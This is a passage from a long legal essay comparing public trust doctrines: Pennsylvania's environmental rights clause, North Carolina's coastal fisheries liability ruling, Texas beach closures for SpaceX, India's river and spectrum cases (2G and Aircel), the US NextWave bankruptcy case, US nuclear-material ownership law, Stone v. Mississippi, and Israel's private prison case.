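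Article I, section 27 of Pennsylvania's constitution, which voters approved in 1971, creates an express trust. It makes the state's public natural resources the common property of all the people, "including generations yet to come", and requires the state to conserve them as trustee. The clause had little effect for decades because officials usually passed a test that a state court devised in 1973. The test was mainly whether they had obeyed the relevant statutes and made a reasonable effort to limit the damage.

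The clause became more powerful in the 2010s, when companies were drilling for gas across the state. In *Robinson Township v. Commonwealth* (2013), the court struck down parts of a law that made towns allow drilling in almost every zone, and the plurality opinion treated the people as the makers of the trust. In 2017 a majority of the court discarded the 1973 test in a suit by the Pennsylvania Environmental Defense Foundation. The state had leased forest land to gas companies, and the legislature had moved much of the money into the general budget. The court held that the royalties still belonged to the trust, so the state had to spend them on conserving natural resources, and it struck down the budget provisions that allowed other uses.

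The court relied on private trust law, under which the money from the sale replaces the gas in the trust, as it would if the sister sold the child's house. This protects the public against a legislature that sells natural resources to balance its budget. It differs from Field's protection because once a company has burned the gas, no later legislature can decide to leave it in the ground.

### North Carolina's fish

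The Pennsylvania court used private trust law to make the state's duty stricter, but in 2026 North Carolina tried to use private trust law to make a similar duty easier to satisfy.

The Coastal Conservation Association of North Carolina, a group of recreational fishers, and 86 citizens sued the state in 2020, claiming it had let commercial fishing ruin coastal fish stocks. Judge Hampson, writing for a unanimous appeals court in *Coastal Conservation Ass'n v. State of N.C.* (2022), let the claim go to trial under the common-law trust and two clauses of the state constitution. The court held that one of those clauses, which preserves the people's right to hunt, fish and harvest wildlife, gives the state a duty to keep fisheries safe from harm "for all time". Coastal Review reported that the state chose not to take the ruling to the state supreme court.

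Judge G. Bryan Collins Jr. heard about six weeks of evidence in January and February 2026. Wake County Superior Court's *Order in Liability Phase* (2026), which he signed on August 17, found that none of the 13 stocks the state manages is viable in the long term. The court took this standard from a 1997 statute that made long-term viability the goal of every state fishery plan. To meet it, a stock needs enough adult fish, including older ones, to keep replacing itself through bad years.

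Five of the 13 stocks were overfished. Fishers were catching spotted seatrout too fast. Red drum was not being caught too fast, but nobody knew whether the stock was already too small. The status of the other six was unknown. The judge counted the unknown stocks against the state, which in 2017 had stopped grading stocks as viable or not. When the plaintiffs asked before trial which stocks were viable, the state replied that it made "no contention" either way.

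This way of counting is harsh, because a stock can be healthy without anyone having proved it, but it is a reasonable way to treat a trustee. If the sister managing the child's house kept no record of the rent, a judge would not excuse her because the boy could not prove how much was missing. Collins made the same point about the fish, writing that the gaps in the data were themselves evidence of bad management.

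The evidence on southern flounder shows how the decline happened. Commercial fishers landed about 4 million pounds a year in the mid-1990s and 0.36 million in 2022, when a quota limited the catch. The species can live for about nine years, but 99 percent of the flounder whose ages state biologists determined in 2022 were four or younger. When the state adopted its first flounder plan in 2005, its biologists recommended cutting the harvest by a third, which meant closing the season by early November. The commission that sets the rules met before a roomful of commercial flounder fishermen and chose a December closure instead. Most of the fish had usually moved offshore by then, so the closure saved almost none.

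That meeting fits the problem Sax described. Commercial fishers were taking 86 percent of the flounder, yet the plan cut their harvest by 15 percent and the recreational harvest by 30 percent. In 2024 recreational anglers had no flounder season, while commercial fishers did. The state called no witnesses to defend the commission's structure.

Other species died mainly as bycatch, fish caught by accident and usually thrown back dead. One expert calculated that shrimp trawlers in the sounds and estuaries had caught about 250 million Atlantic croaker in one year. North Carolina relies on a plan shared with other Atlantic states to manage croaker, spot and weakfish, so they are not among the 13 stocks. The judge found that none of the three was viable either.

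Three months after the trial, the state proposed that a trustee should be liable only for acting in bad faith or without ordinary prudence. Collins traced this test to two cases from the 1870s and 1880s that had excused private trustees who invested in Confederate bonds or currency. The state had also argued for years that the public trust was unrelated to private trust law. Collins refused to apply the test and added that the state would have failed it anyway. He also rejected the arguments that the state owes nothing to future generations and that it meets its duty as long as people can catch some kind of fish.

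The most debatable step in the ruling is the link between the statute and the constitution. Collins treated long-term viability as essentially the same standard that the trust and the constitution impose, so missing the statutory goal was enough for a breach. That makes the state answerable for results, whereas a private trustee usually answers for a lack of care. A careful agency could miss the target because the water warmed or another state's boats took the fish. The difference may not have changed the outcome here, because the judge also found decades of poor decisions, but it would matter to an agency with a better record.

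The evidence was also one-sided. The plaintiffs had three experts on fisheries management, and the state had none who testified about its system as a whole. One of the three, Louis Daniel, was criticizing a system he had run as director of the state's fisheries agency from 2007 to 2016. The judge found him biased at times because of the way he had left, but credible on the main points. Paul (2026), in *Bad optics and bad politics with fisheries decision*, accuses the state's lawyers of barely defending the case and thinks the plaintiffs' real aim is to ban commercial net fishing in inshore waters. The head of a commercial fishing group had warned in Coastal Review's *Appeals court says fisheries lawsuit can move forward* (2022) that the theory could spread to other industries. Commercial fishers are also members of the public, so a trustee has to be fair to both them and anglers.

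The August order decided only that the state was liable. Collins gave the two sides 45 days to report on how to schedule the next phase, which will decide the remedy. The plaintiffs want a declaration and orders about future management, not damages. This remedy should be more manageable than the plan in *Juliana*, because the state controls seasons, nets and catch limits, and biologists can measure whether a stock recovers. Orders that require spending will be harder. The state has 58 marine patrol officers for 2.5 million acres of water, and a judge who ordered it to hire more would be setting part of its budget.

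Weston (2026) reports in *State appeals court ruling that found it failed its constitutional duty to protect coastal fisheries* that the state has appealed. The state's lawyers argue that the ruling overlooks climate change and limited budgets. The climate argument may be difficult to win on this record because Collins excluded a state biologist's opinions on climate change.

### A beach closed for rockets

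Texas also has a public right in its constitution, and on paper it is stronger than North Carolina's. Langford and Lindell (2026) report in *Texas Supreme Court blocks bid to stop SpaceX beach closures* that 77 percent of voters supported the 2009 amendment. It gives the public an "unrestricted right to use" the state's Gulf beaches, which it describes as a permanent easement, but it "does not create a private right of enforcement".

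Four years later the legislature let Cameron County close Boca Chica Beach on launch days, because SpaceX wanted to build a rocket site next to it. The federal aviation regulator would approve the site only if the company could keep people away during launches. SaveRGV, an environmental group, sued the county and the state's land office in 2021. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, its petition alleged closures of up to 450 hours a year. The Sierra Club and the Carrizo/Comecrudo Nation of Texas joined the suit. The groups asked for a declaration that the 2013 law was void, but not for damages or an order against SpaceX.

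On June 19, 2026, the Texas Supreme Court unanimously ended the case. Justice Rebeca Huddle's opinion in *Texas General Land Office v. SaveRGV* (2026) did not decide whether the closures are constitutional. Governments in Texas are immune from suit unless the plaintiff has a valid claim, and the court held that private groups could have no such claim under this amendment. Huddle read the amendment's last sentence in light of a 1959 statute on open beaches, which leaves almost all enforcement to state and county officials. The statute's only provision for private suits covers landowners whose property rights are affected.

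The groups had a good reply. The amendment is in the state's bill of rights, and another clause there voids any law that conflicts with those rights. Texans can normally ask a court to declare such a law void, so they did not need the 2009 amendment to "create" a right to sue. Huddle accepted the general rule but held that this amendment's express words displaced it. Her reading fits the text and the earlier statute, but the evidence of what voters understood is thin. The court found only one publication from the time that mentioned the sentence, a newspaper editorial.

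The ruling leaves no one likely to enforce the public's right in this dispute. The court's reading relies on the county, the land office and the attorney general to protect access, but the county closes the beach, the land office has to approve closures on summer weekends and some holidays, and the attorney general defended the law in court. The tribe can still bring a separate claim that the closures interfere with its religious practices, but it can't base that claim on the beach amendment.

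Leaving enforcement to officials works reasonably well when a hotel puts up a fence, because they have no particular reason to side with the hotel, but it works badly when the government itself has agreed to close the beach. Texans have kept the easement, but they cannot go to court over a closure by the state. The case for relying on officials is that they can weigh a few hundred hours of closure against public safety and jobs, and voters can replace them, whereas a lawsuit by one group could hold up a project that most beachgoers support.

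### The motel on the Beas

India's Supreme Court took the opposite position on who may raise a claim. *M.C. Mehta v. Kamal Nath*, decided in December 1996 and reported in 1997, began when the court read a newspaper article about a motel on the Beas River in Himachal Pradesh and took up the matter itself. The motel's owners had links to the family of Kamal Nath, who was India's environment minister when the national government approved a lease of riverside forest land to the motel. After floods threatened the site, the motel company used bulldozers to dredge the river and change its course.

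Justice Kuldip Singh wrote that India's legal system includes the public trust doctrine because it is based on English common law. He relied heavily on American sources, including Sax's article, the Chicago harbor case and *National Audubon*. He concluded that the state had plainly breached the trust by leasing such fragile land for private profit. The court cancelled the lease and ordered the state to take back the land and restore it. The motel had to pay for the restoration and remove what it had built on the riverbank. In 2002 the court added damages of one million rupees.

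The Indian court's order went further than Field's. Himachal Pradesh, unlike Illinois, had not tried to revoke its grant, and the court also ordered repairs. No one had to prove that they fished in the Beas or lived downstream. But a court that relies on newspapers to find its cases will hear about a minister's motel sooner than about an obscure lease on another river.

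## Radio spectrum in India and the United States

India's Supreme Court soon extended the principle it had announced in the motel case from rivers to radio frequencies. It relied on the public trust in 2012 to cancel 122 telephone licenses, and again in 2026 to keep an insolvent phone company's frequencies from its banks. American statutes similarly describe radio frequencies as something a company may use but not own, yet in 2003 the US Supreme Court let a bankrupt company keep its licenses.

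### What a spectrum license conveys

Radio spectrum is the range of frequencies that phones, broadcasters and Wi-Fi routers use to send signals through the air. A frequency is the number of times a wave oscillates each second. One band that Indian phone companies use is around 900 megahertz, or 900 million oscillations a second.

A receiver finds a signal by tuning to its frequency and filtering out the others. If two nearby transmitters use the same frequency at once, their waves add together at the antenna, and the filter lets both through. An old car radio then plays a whistle or two voices at the same time, while a phone may lose so much data that the call drops. Transmitters also leak a little into neighboring frequencies. Stations far enough apart, such as one in Delhi and one in Chennai, can share a channel. Engineers can also make devices take turns or use different codes, but somebody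 has to organize the sharing.

A license lets a company transmit in a particular band and area, below a set power, for a set number of years. Much of its value comes from the government's promise to keep others off the band. Wi-Fi works without this promise because the devices transmit at low power and wait until the channel is clear. Anyone may use the Wi-Fi bands, much as anyone could fish from the shore under Roman law.

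Spectrum doesn't wear out. When a transmitter stops, its frequency can be used again as well as before. The Indian judges of 2026 called spectrum "non-renewable" shortly before quoting the 2012 decision, which called it "renewable", and the 2012 description is better. A bad grant can waste years of use and a lot of public money, but it can't ruin a frequency the way Los Angeles nearly ruined Mono Lake. Spectrum was worth nothing until people invented radio, and using it still requires towers and handsets. But the frequencies existed before radio, so they roughly fit the Indian court's earlier description of trust resources as gifts of nature.

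### The 2G licenses

In January 2008 India's telecom department, under minister A. Raja, issued 122 licenses for mobile service, which came with second-generation (2G) spectrum. It charged the price companies had paid in 2001, although the number of mobile subscribers in India had since grown from a few million to more than 200 million.

The department claimed to be serving applicants in the order they had applied. But it ignored applications that arrived in the last week before its announced deadline, and on January 10 it gave the remaining applicants less than an hour's notice to collect their letters. It then gave priority to whoever met the payment conditions first. Some of the winners soon sold large stakes to foreign phone companies for far more than the licenses had cost.

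The Centre for Public Interest Litigation, a campaigning group, and several individuals challenged the licenses, and on February 2, 2012, two judges cancelled all of them. The judges wrote that natural resources "belong to the people but the State legally owns them" on the people's behalf, a passage that reappears in the Supreme Court of India's *State Bank of India versus Union of India & Ors* (2026). A government must therefore respect both equality and the public trust when it distributes them. The judges thought first come, first served was unfair because people with contacts in the department would hear of an opening before anyone else. They thought a fair, well-publicized auction was perhaps the best method and ordered the government to use one.

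This use of the trust is closer to Sax's than to Field's. The judges objected only to how the department had chosen the companies, not to private companies using the frequencies. They could probably have reached the same result under the constitution's guarantee of equality alone, since Indian courts had long used it against arbitrary government contracts.

The companies also lost money. Loop Telecom asked for its entry fees back, but the Supreme Court of India (2022) refused because Loop shared the blame for the unlawful scheme it had benefited from. In 2017 a trial court acquitted Raja and the other defendants for lack of proof. The cancellation did not depend on the criminal charges and still stands.

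### When a government must hold an auction

The 2012 ruling alarmed ministers, who wondered whether they had to auction coal, land and every other natural resource. They asked the Supreme Court for an advisory opinion, and in September 2012 five judges answered that the constitution requires no particular method of allocating natural resources.

Article 39(b) of India's constitution directs the state to distribute the ownership and control of the community's "material resources" to best serve the common good. The judges did not think this always meant getting the highest price. A government might, for example, charge a company less for frequencies if it agreed to serve remote villages. But the judges warned that when officials give scarce resources to profit-seeking companies without any social purpose, a method that is not competitive and does not maximize revenue may be arbitrary and therefore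 unconstitutional.

Justice P. S. Narasimha, who wrote the 2026 judgment, summarized the 2012 opinion as forbidding the state to part with a natural resource unless its policy has a social or welfare purpose. That is stricter than the passage he quoted, which allows a government without such a purpose to sell rights to the highest bidder.

### Aircel's insolvency

Aircel was a mid-sized phone company with 20-year licenses from December 2006, so the 2G ruling did not affect it. In auctions between 2010 and 2016, it paid about 62 billion rupees for rights to use spectrum. In 2014 a group of Indian lenders including State Bank of India agreed to lend it 137 billion rupees, then worth about $2.3 billion, and took mortgages as security.

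Aircel failed to pay its license fees. When the telecom department tried to collect them, the company filed for insolvency in March 2018. The department claimed 99 billion rupees.

Filing under India's Insolvency and Bankruptcy Code brings a moratorium, which stops creditors from collecting while a court-appointed professional runs the company and looks for a buyer. The banks and other financial creditors vote on the bids. Once a tribunal approves the winning plan, the plan binds everyone, including creditors who will get only a fraction of what they are owed. Suppliers and other "operational" creditors usually recover less than banks, and the telecom department had filed its claim as an operational creditor.

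According to The Daily Brief's *SBI fights the court on what a telecom loan means* (2026), Aircel owed its financial creditors about 590 billion rupees, and the winning bidder, UV Asset Reconstruction Company, offered about 196 billion. The bidder assumed it would get the spectrum rights. The creditors approved the plan in 2019 and the tribunal approved it in 2020.

The department appealed, and in 2021 an appeals tribunal treated the right to use spectrum as an asset that could pass through insolvency, but held that nobody could transfer it until the arrears owed to the government had been paid in full. It feared that a phone company could otherwise use insolvency to escape its debts and leave the government with "peanuts". It also held that the government was the *cestui que trust* (the old term for a beneficiary) of the spectrum, but it must have meant trustee, because it went on to say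 that the people owned the spectrum. Both the banks and the government appealed.

### The judgment of February 2026

On February 13, 2026, Narasimha and Justice Atul Chandurkar ruled for the government. They began with Article 39(b), arguing that if spectrum is a material resource of the community, its ownership and control must be secured for citizens. Courts can't enforce Article 39(b) directly, because it belongs to a part of the constitution that guides lawmakers, but the judges used it to interpret two ordinary statutes that seemed to conflict.

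The Telegraph Act of 1885 gives the central government the exclusive privilege of running telecommunications and lets it license others to do so. According to LiveLaw's *Telecom Spectrum Community Resource, IBC Can't Determine Its Ownership & Control* (2026), the judges held that a license takes the form of a contract but comes from sovereign power. It gives the company a limited, conditional and revocable right of use. Harlan also read the Chicago harbor grant as revocable, but Aircel, unlike the railroad, had paid a great deal up front.

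The other was the insolvency code, which excludes property that belongs to somebody else. Aircel had listed its spectrum rights as an intangible asset in its accounts, but the judges thought this showed only that it expected to control the income from them. Rules from 2015 let phone companies sell spectrum rights to one another if the department approves and somebody pays the arrears. The judges would not let an insolvent company transfer the same rights on easier terms.

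The banks' security failed too. According to the law firm Khaitan & Co, the banks had signed a three-way agreement with Aircel and the department. If Aircel defaulted, the banks could propose another company to take over the license, but the department had to approve it. If no suitable company came forward, the license would end and the department would be paid first from the sale of Aircel's assets. Business Standard (2026) reported that the judgment cleared the way for the department to take back spectrum from Aircel and two other insolvent companies, Reliance Communications and Videocon.

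### What the banks had lent against

The banks accepted that the airwaves belong to the public, but argued that Aircel had bought a right to use them for a number of years and that this right was valuable property. The Daily Brief compares it to a 99-year lease of government land, which the tenant can mortgage or sell without owning the land. The government had treated spectrum rights in much the same way when it let Airtel buy some from Aircel in 2016.

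Shreyas Gupta, a lawyer at the firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas, makes a similar criticism of the judgment. A mining company's lease is worth money even though the company doesn't own the minerals underground. Gupta also notes that the government might take back the spectrum and still claim its unpaid fees from whatever the company has left. The professional running an insolvent phone company has a legal duty to keep it in business, which is impossible without spectrum.

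The banks are right to distinguish the airwaves from the right to use them, but that distinction alone doesn't entitle them to the money. A tenant who owes years of rent often can't transfer a lease without the landlord's consent, and the landlord can insist on being paid first. The banks had signed an agreement containing that kind of condition. They could fairly expect the spectrum rights to count as an Aircel asset, but they had less reason to expect a buyer to get those rights free of the government's claims. The tribunal's 2021 compromise fits both points better than the Supreme Court's ruling does. Dubey (2026), in *Sovereignty Without Foreclosure*, likewise proposes treating a spectrum license as a "conditional asset".

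The court has so far let the judgment stand. Reliance Communications, whose own rescue plan depended on selling spectrum, asked it to review the judgment in March 2026, and State Bank of India filed a separate petition that spring. Tijori Alerts, an investor news service, reports that the court dismissed the petitions from Reliance Communications and its affiliate Reliance Telecom in an order of July 28. Its notice mentions only those two companies, so the outcome of State Bank's petition is less clear.

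The department has also called in about 8 billion rupees of bank guarantees for Reliance Communications' unpaid spectrum installments. The company asked the Supreme Court to intervene, but the court declined, as Thyagarajan reports in *Supreme Court refuses RCom plea against invocation of ₹802 crore bank guarantees*.

In October the insolvency professional running Reliance Communications filed a curative petition, the last and rarely successful way to reopen a Supreme Court judgment in India. According to Business Standard's *RCom RP files curative petition, challenging February SC spectrum ruling* (2026), the professional warns that courts could extend the ruling to mining leases, oil licenses and water rights for hydroelectric dams. The petition also relies on a clause of the insolvency code that bars the government from terminating a license during the moratorium if the company is paying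 its current dues, which Reliance Communications says it was.

### Use without ownership in the United States

American law could have let broadcasters own their frequencies. In 1926 a federal court held that the Secretary of Commerce, who had been assigning frequencies to radio stations, had no power to enforce the assignments. Stations began moving to better frequencies and interfering with one another's broadcasts. The owner of the Chicago station WGN sued a newcomer. An Illinois judge held that WGN had acquired a right to its frequency by using it first, which was much the same rule that California's miners had applied to streams.

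Congress stopped such rights from developing. The Radio Act of 1927 and the Communications Act of 1934 provided for licenses that allow "the use of such channels, but not the ownership thereof". A licensee must waive any claim to the frequency against the government's power to regulate it, and needs the approval of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to transfer the license.

For decades the FCC gave broadcasting licenses away and expected public service in return. Lawyers called the broadcasters "public trustees", which made the private company the trustee and the government its supervisor, whereas in the Chicago harbor case the state was the trustee. In 1966 a federal appeals court let viewers in Jackson, Mississippi, oppose the renewal of a television station's license over its treatment of Black people and of civil rights. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme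 Court upheld a rule that made a small Pennsylvania station give a writer free airtime to answer a personal attack. The Court reasoned that there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted to broadcast, so the government could make those who got one share it.

The economist Ronald Coase had already attacked this reasoning in a 1959 article, *The Federal Communications Commission*. He argued that almost everything people want is scarce, including land and labor, and that scarce things are usually distributed by selling them. He proposed selling the rights to use frequencies to the highest bidder. Congress did not authorize auctions until 1993, after trying lotteries for cellular licenses. In 1989 a group of dentists won the license for Cape Cod in a lottery and resold it for about $41 million, the same kind of profit that some of the Indian 2G companies later made. One stated aim of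 the 1993 law was to recover part of the value of the "public spectrum resource" for the public.

### NextWave's licenses

NextWave, a new company, bid about $4.7 billion for 63 mobile phone licenses at an FCC auction in 1996. It paid about $500 million down and promised to pay the rest in installments. The FCC took a security interest in the licenses, and its terms cancelled them automatically if NextWave stopped paying. Spectrum prices then fell, NextWave couldn't raise the money to build a network, and it filed for bankruptcy in 1998.

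NextWave first argued that the licenses had been worth only about $1 billion when it received them, and a bankruptcy judge agreed to cut its debt accordingly. A federal appeals court in New York reversed that decision in 1999, holding that the FCC, not a bankruptcy judge, should decide who gets a license and on what conditions. The Indian judges would take a similar view of their own insolvency tribunals in 2026. After the New York ruling, NextWave offered to pay the remaining $4.3 billion in full, but the FCC replied that the licenses had already been cancelled. It auctioned the frequencies again, and the bids came to about $16 billion.

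The Supreme Court ruled for NextWave in *FCC v. NextWave Personal Communications* (2003). The US Bankruptcy Code bars government bodies from revoking a bankrupt company's license solely because the company has not paid a debt that bankruptcy can discharge. The FCC argued that it had a regulatory reason for the cancellation, because full and timely payment showed which bidder would put the spectrum to best use. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that this reason was irrelevant, because the missed payment had triggered the cancellation and Congress had made no exception for regulators.

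Justice Stephen Breyer, the only dissenter, thought Congress had meant to stop officials from punishing people for going bankrupt, not to stop the government from enforcing a lien as a private seller could. His reading makes good commercial sense but is hard to reconcile with the statute's wording. NextWave later returned some of its spectrum to the FCC in a settlement and sold most of the rest to Cingular and Verizon for several billion dollars.

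### Who pays when a licensee fails

Differences in the bankruptcy statutes explain much of why Aircel's creditors lost and NextWave won. Both countries accept that a company may use spectrum but not own it, so that idea can't explain the different outcomes. The American clause protected NextWave's licenses outright, while the Indian one applies only during the moratorium and only if the company keeps up its current payments. The Indian government also stood to lose more, because Aircel's rescue plan would have wiped out most of what the company owed the telecom department, while NextWave had offered to pay the FCC in full.

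The trust mattered most in deciding whether a right to use public property counts as an asset of the company that bought it, a question the Indian statute left open. Starting from the trust made it easier for the judges to answer no. American courts have taken a middle position in disputes between private creditors. In *In re Tracy Broadcasting* (2012), a federal appeals court held that a lender's security could cover the money from a future sale of a broadcasting license, even though the FCC would still have to approve the buyer. The ruling gave the lender a claim to the frequency's value while leaving the frequency under public control.

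India's ruling was mostly about money. Private phone companies will probably use the frequencies whichever side wins, and the government can license them again for another 20 years. The ruling helps the telecom department at the banks' expense, but the government owns most of State Bank of India, so taxpayers bear part of the loss. Banks may also lend less against spectrum or charge more, and companies that can't borrow as cheaply will bid less at auctions, which could offset some of what the public gains from Aircel's case.

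The trust also served a different party in each of the two Indian cases. In 2012 it helped citizens challenge a minister who had given licenses to favored companies. In 2026 the government used it to defend its own claim for unpaid fees, and nobody in the case asked whether the department had managed the spectrum well. If the department takes back Aircel's frequencies and assigns them cheaply to a company with connections in the ministry, anyone who objects will have to rely on the 2012 ruling, because the 2026 ruling will not help them.

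## Nuclear material and prisons: two tests of what a state may hand over

Unlike the radio frequencies that India's judges protected, plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, and no US state received any on joining the union. Congress nevertheless took ownership of all the plutonium in the country in 1946. It gave up that ownership in 1964 but kept the power to license whoever held the material. In 2009 Israel's Supreme Court refused to let the state make a similar exchange by handing a prison to a private operator, even though state supervisors would have worked inside it. Neither country relied on the public trust doctrine. The US laws concerned a technology that could kill on a huge scale in the wrong hands, while the Israeli ruling concerned the power to imprison people.

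### Public ownership of fissionable material

At the end of the Second World War, the federal government owned nearly everything in the United States that could make material for an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had built it with about $2 billion of public money. Congress therefore only had to decide whether to let a private industry develop, without having to take an existing one away from its owners.

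The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians and gave it title to all "fissionable material", mainly plutonium and uranium enriched in the isotope 235, which sustains a chain reaction most easily. This included material not yet made. If a private laboratory later produced a little plutonium with its own money, the Commission owned it at once and owed the laboratory compensation. The laboratory might get permission to keep the plutonium but could never own it.

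The Commission also had to own every plant that made such material, except research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Private companies could run the Commission's plants under contract, as General Electric did with the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington State. Private owners could keep uranium ore, but they needed a license to sell more than a trivial amount of it once it was mined.

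Congress told the Commission to give researchers enough of the material for "widespread independent research", in amounts too small for a weapon, and to recall it from anyone who ignored the safety rules. Industrial use required a license. Before the Commission could license a new use, Congress had to receive a report on the likely social, economic and international effects and then have 90 days in session to respond. Each license was nonexclusive, ran for a fixed term, and could be revoked at any time. If a license might help someone build a monopoly, the Commission had to refuse it or attach conditions. These requirements were much stricter than those the Illinois legislature set when it gave away Chicago's harbor.

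Congress also controlled information about atomic energy. It defined "restricted data" as all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power, unless the Commission had cleared the data for publication. This applied whoever had discovered the information, so lawyers later called it "born secret". Anyone who passed it on intending to injure the United States could be executed. Inventors could no longer patent anything useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and had to report such inventions to the Commission. Congress revoked existing patents on them and promised compensation.

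### The arguments in Congress

The fiercest argument of 1945 and 1946 was over whether military officers should help run the new atomic energy commission. Public ownership of nuclear material was less controversial. The War Department backed a bill that would have let officers take part, but many Manhattan Project scientists campaigned against it. Congress eventually passed a bill from Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut that put the commission under civilian control.

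The main reason for government ownership was security. Anyone with enough plutonium had already done the hardest part of making a bomb, and a private owner might sell some. In March 1946, a government report overseen by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority own the dangerous plants everywhere, because inspectors would find it very hard to tell whether a national plant was secretly being used for weapons. If no country could lawfully run such a plant, the existence of one would be a warning. The same reasoning applies to companies. Congress provided that any later international agreement would override the 1946 act.

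Congress also admitted in the act's opening section that the effect of civilian atomic energy on society "cannot now be determined" and that any legislation would need revision. This is close to Justice Field's argument that a legislature can't sell the discretion of its successors. If Congress had let companies acquire permanent rights in 1946, a later Congress that understood the technology better would have had to buy them back.

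Opponents in the House attacked the limits on patents as socialism. The House voted to remove the limits, but House and Senate negotiators restored them. James Newman, who had helped draft the act, accepted part of the charge. In a 1948 book with Byron Miller, he called atomic energy "an island of socialism in the midst of a free enterprise economy".

The act was still a weaker restraint than the one Field imposed on Illinois. It barred private people from owning fissionable material and the Commission from selling it to them, but Congress could change the law.

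### From title to license

Congress changed its mind in two steps. It first let private companies own reactors under license, in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, partly because President Eisenhower wanted American industry to lead in civilian nuclear power. A utility could own the whole plant but had to lease the enriched uranium from the Commission, because the fuel remained public property.

According to notes in the U.S. Code, Congress formally found in 1954 that public title to "special nuclear material", the new name for fissionable material, was essential to the common defense and security. Every reactor license also had to state that title to this material remained with the United States at all times.

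Ten years later, Congress used the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) to delete the finding, the license condition and the ownership rule. Utilities could now own their fuel, and from mid-1973 they would have to, because the government would stop leasing it to them. Supporters argued that leasing tied up public money in what had become an ordinary business. They also thought a license could protect the public equally well whoever owned the uranium. Congress stated in the act that private ownership did not reduce the Commission's responsibility for security and safety.

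The remaining conditions were strict. Under *42 USC 2073*, which covers distribution of the material, a license holder has only the rights to the material that the license defines. The government can take the material back in a war or national emergency, and it may not distribute any on terms that would let the user build a weapon. The owner can't sell fuel to an unlicensed buyer or keep inspectors away from it. For a utility, owning the fuel therefore mostly means paying for it and bearing the loss if its price falls.

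### What the license protects

Public title had done little to protect against theft or carelessness. In 1965 the Commission could not account for about 200 pounds of government-owned highly enriched uranium at a private fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. Ownership entitled the Commission to about $1 million from the company, but investigators never established whether somebody had stolen the uranium or the plant had lost it in its pipes, floors and waste. Better locks, measurements and inspections would have helped more than public title, and the Commission could require them of a private owner.

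In 1964, Congress let companies own the nuclear material they needed for power stations but kept the ban on private ownership of weapons, where a single failure could have been catastrophic. No private owner in the United States has built a nuclear weapon since then. This is weaker evidence for licensing than it seems, because ordinary reactor fuel contains too little uranium-235 for a bomb.

How well licensing works also depends heavily on who grants the licenses. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and critics said it was too easy on the industry. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the licensing to a separate body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Public ownership would not have solved this problem, since the same commissioners would have acted as the owner.

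A license is much less useful when the public needs a company to provide a service. In 1998 the U.S. government sold its uranium enrichment business to private investors. The company closed its last big plant in 2013 and filed for bankruptcy the next year, which left the country with one commercial enrichment plant, owned by the European company Urenco. Regulators could have shut down an unsafe plant, but they could not make investors keep an unprofitable one open. The Chicago harbor grant had the same weakness, because it let the railroad put off improving the harbor indefinitely.

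Information was the hardest part to control, because the Commission could recall a cylinder of uranium from a careless laboratory but could not take back an explanation once people had read it. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge in Wisconsin to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The author had worked this out from unclassified sources and interviews. Six months later another publication printed similar material, and the government dropped the case.

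### The lottery that Mississippi took back

Under the 1964 act, the government gave up its exclusive ownership of the material but kept the power to regulate it. *Stone v. Mississippi*, an American case about a lottery, suggests that a legislature could not have given up that power.

In 1867 Mississippi's legislature granted a company the right to run a lottery for 25 years. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), the company paid $5,000 at the start and $1,000 a year, and owed the state a percentage of its ticket sales. The following year the state adopted a new constitution that banned lotteries, including those already authorized. In 1874 the attorney general sued to close the company down. The company replied that the state was breaking a contract, as the Illinois Central would argue a few years later.

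Chief Justice Morrison Waite accepted that the charter promised 25 years, although its drafters had tried to disguise what they were selling. But he held that the legislature had no power to make the promise, because it "cannot bargain away the police power of a State" (opinion reproduced by FindLaw). A lottery company has permission to operate under current law and takes the risk that the law will change. In a later case from Kentucky, the U.S. Supreme Court called a lottery grant a mere license that the state may revoke at any time.

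Field used a similar idea in 1892 when he compared the harbor trust with the police power, but *Stone* supports the other side of the Chicago case at least as well. Waite also wrote that a state may make irrevocable grants of property if they leave its lawmaking power intact, which is roughly what Justice Shiras thought Illinois had done. On Waite's reasoning, a state may sell the lakebed or the uranium as long as it does not also promise never to regulate the buyer.

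The rule doesn't always save the government money either. In the 1980s federal regulators promised favorable accounting treatment to healthy savings banks that took over failing ones, and Congress then changed the law. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court let the banks seek damages. A government that can't promise to leave the law alone may still promise to pay if it changes the law, and a large enough payment could discourage a later legislature from changing it.

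*Stone* would not bar a private prison, because the state could hire the company, keep making the rules, and end the arrangement when it chose. Israel's government planned a private prison on almost exactly these terms.

### A private prison near Beer-Sheba

Israel's prisons were badly overcrowded. In 2004 the Knesset, the country's parliament, passed a law that let a private company build and run one prison for up to 800 inmates near Beer-Sheba, in the south. The concession would last almost 25 years. The government expected to save between 290 and 350 million shekels, or 20 to 25 percent of what a similar state prison would cost.

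The company's governor could have held an inmate in isolation for 48 hours, ordered a strip search and approved force to carry out a search. Guards on the walls could have carried guns, and the governor would have given the parole board a view on whether an inmate deserved early release. Only state officials could have held disciplinary trials or ordered longer isolation.

The Knesset had tried to prevent abuse. The company's fee could not depend on the number of inmates, so it would have no reason to keep people longer. State inspectors would work on site, inmates could petition the courts as they could in any other prison, and the company would pay penalties if it missed its targets or if an inmate died of unnatural causes. The government could cancel the permit if the company broke its terms.

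A law school's human rights division and a retired senior prison officer challenged the law in 2005. In March 2009, when the prison was nearly ready, the court stopped it from opening. That November, in *Academic Center of Law and Business v. Minister of Finance* (2009), eight of the nine judges struck the law down.

### Liberty, dignity and the company's motive

The challengers' first argument was that a for-profit company would treat inmates worse than the state did. Dorit Beinisch, the court's president, thought the worry was reasonable but did not rely on it, because the evidence from other countries was mixed and Israel planned closer supervision than most of those countries had. She therefore assumed that inmates in the private prison would be treated no worse than those in state-run prisons.

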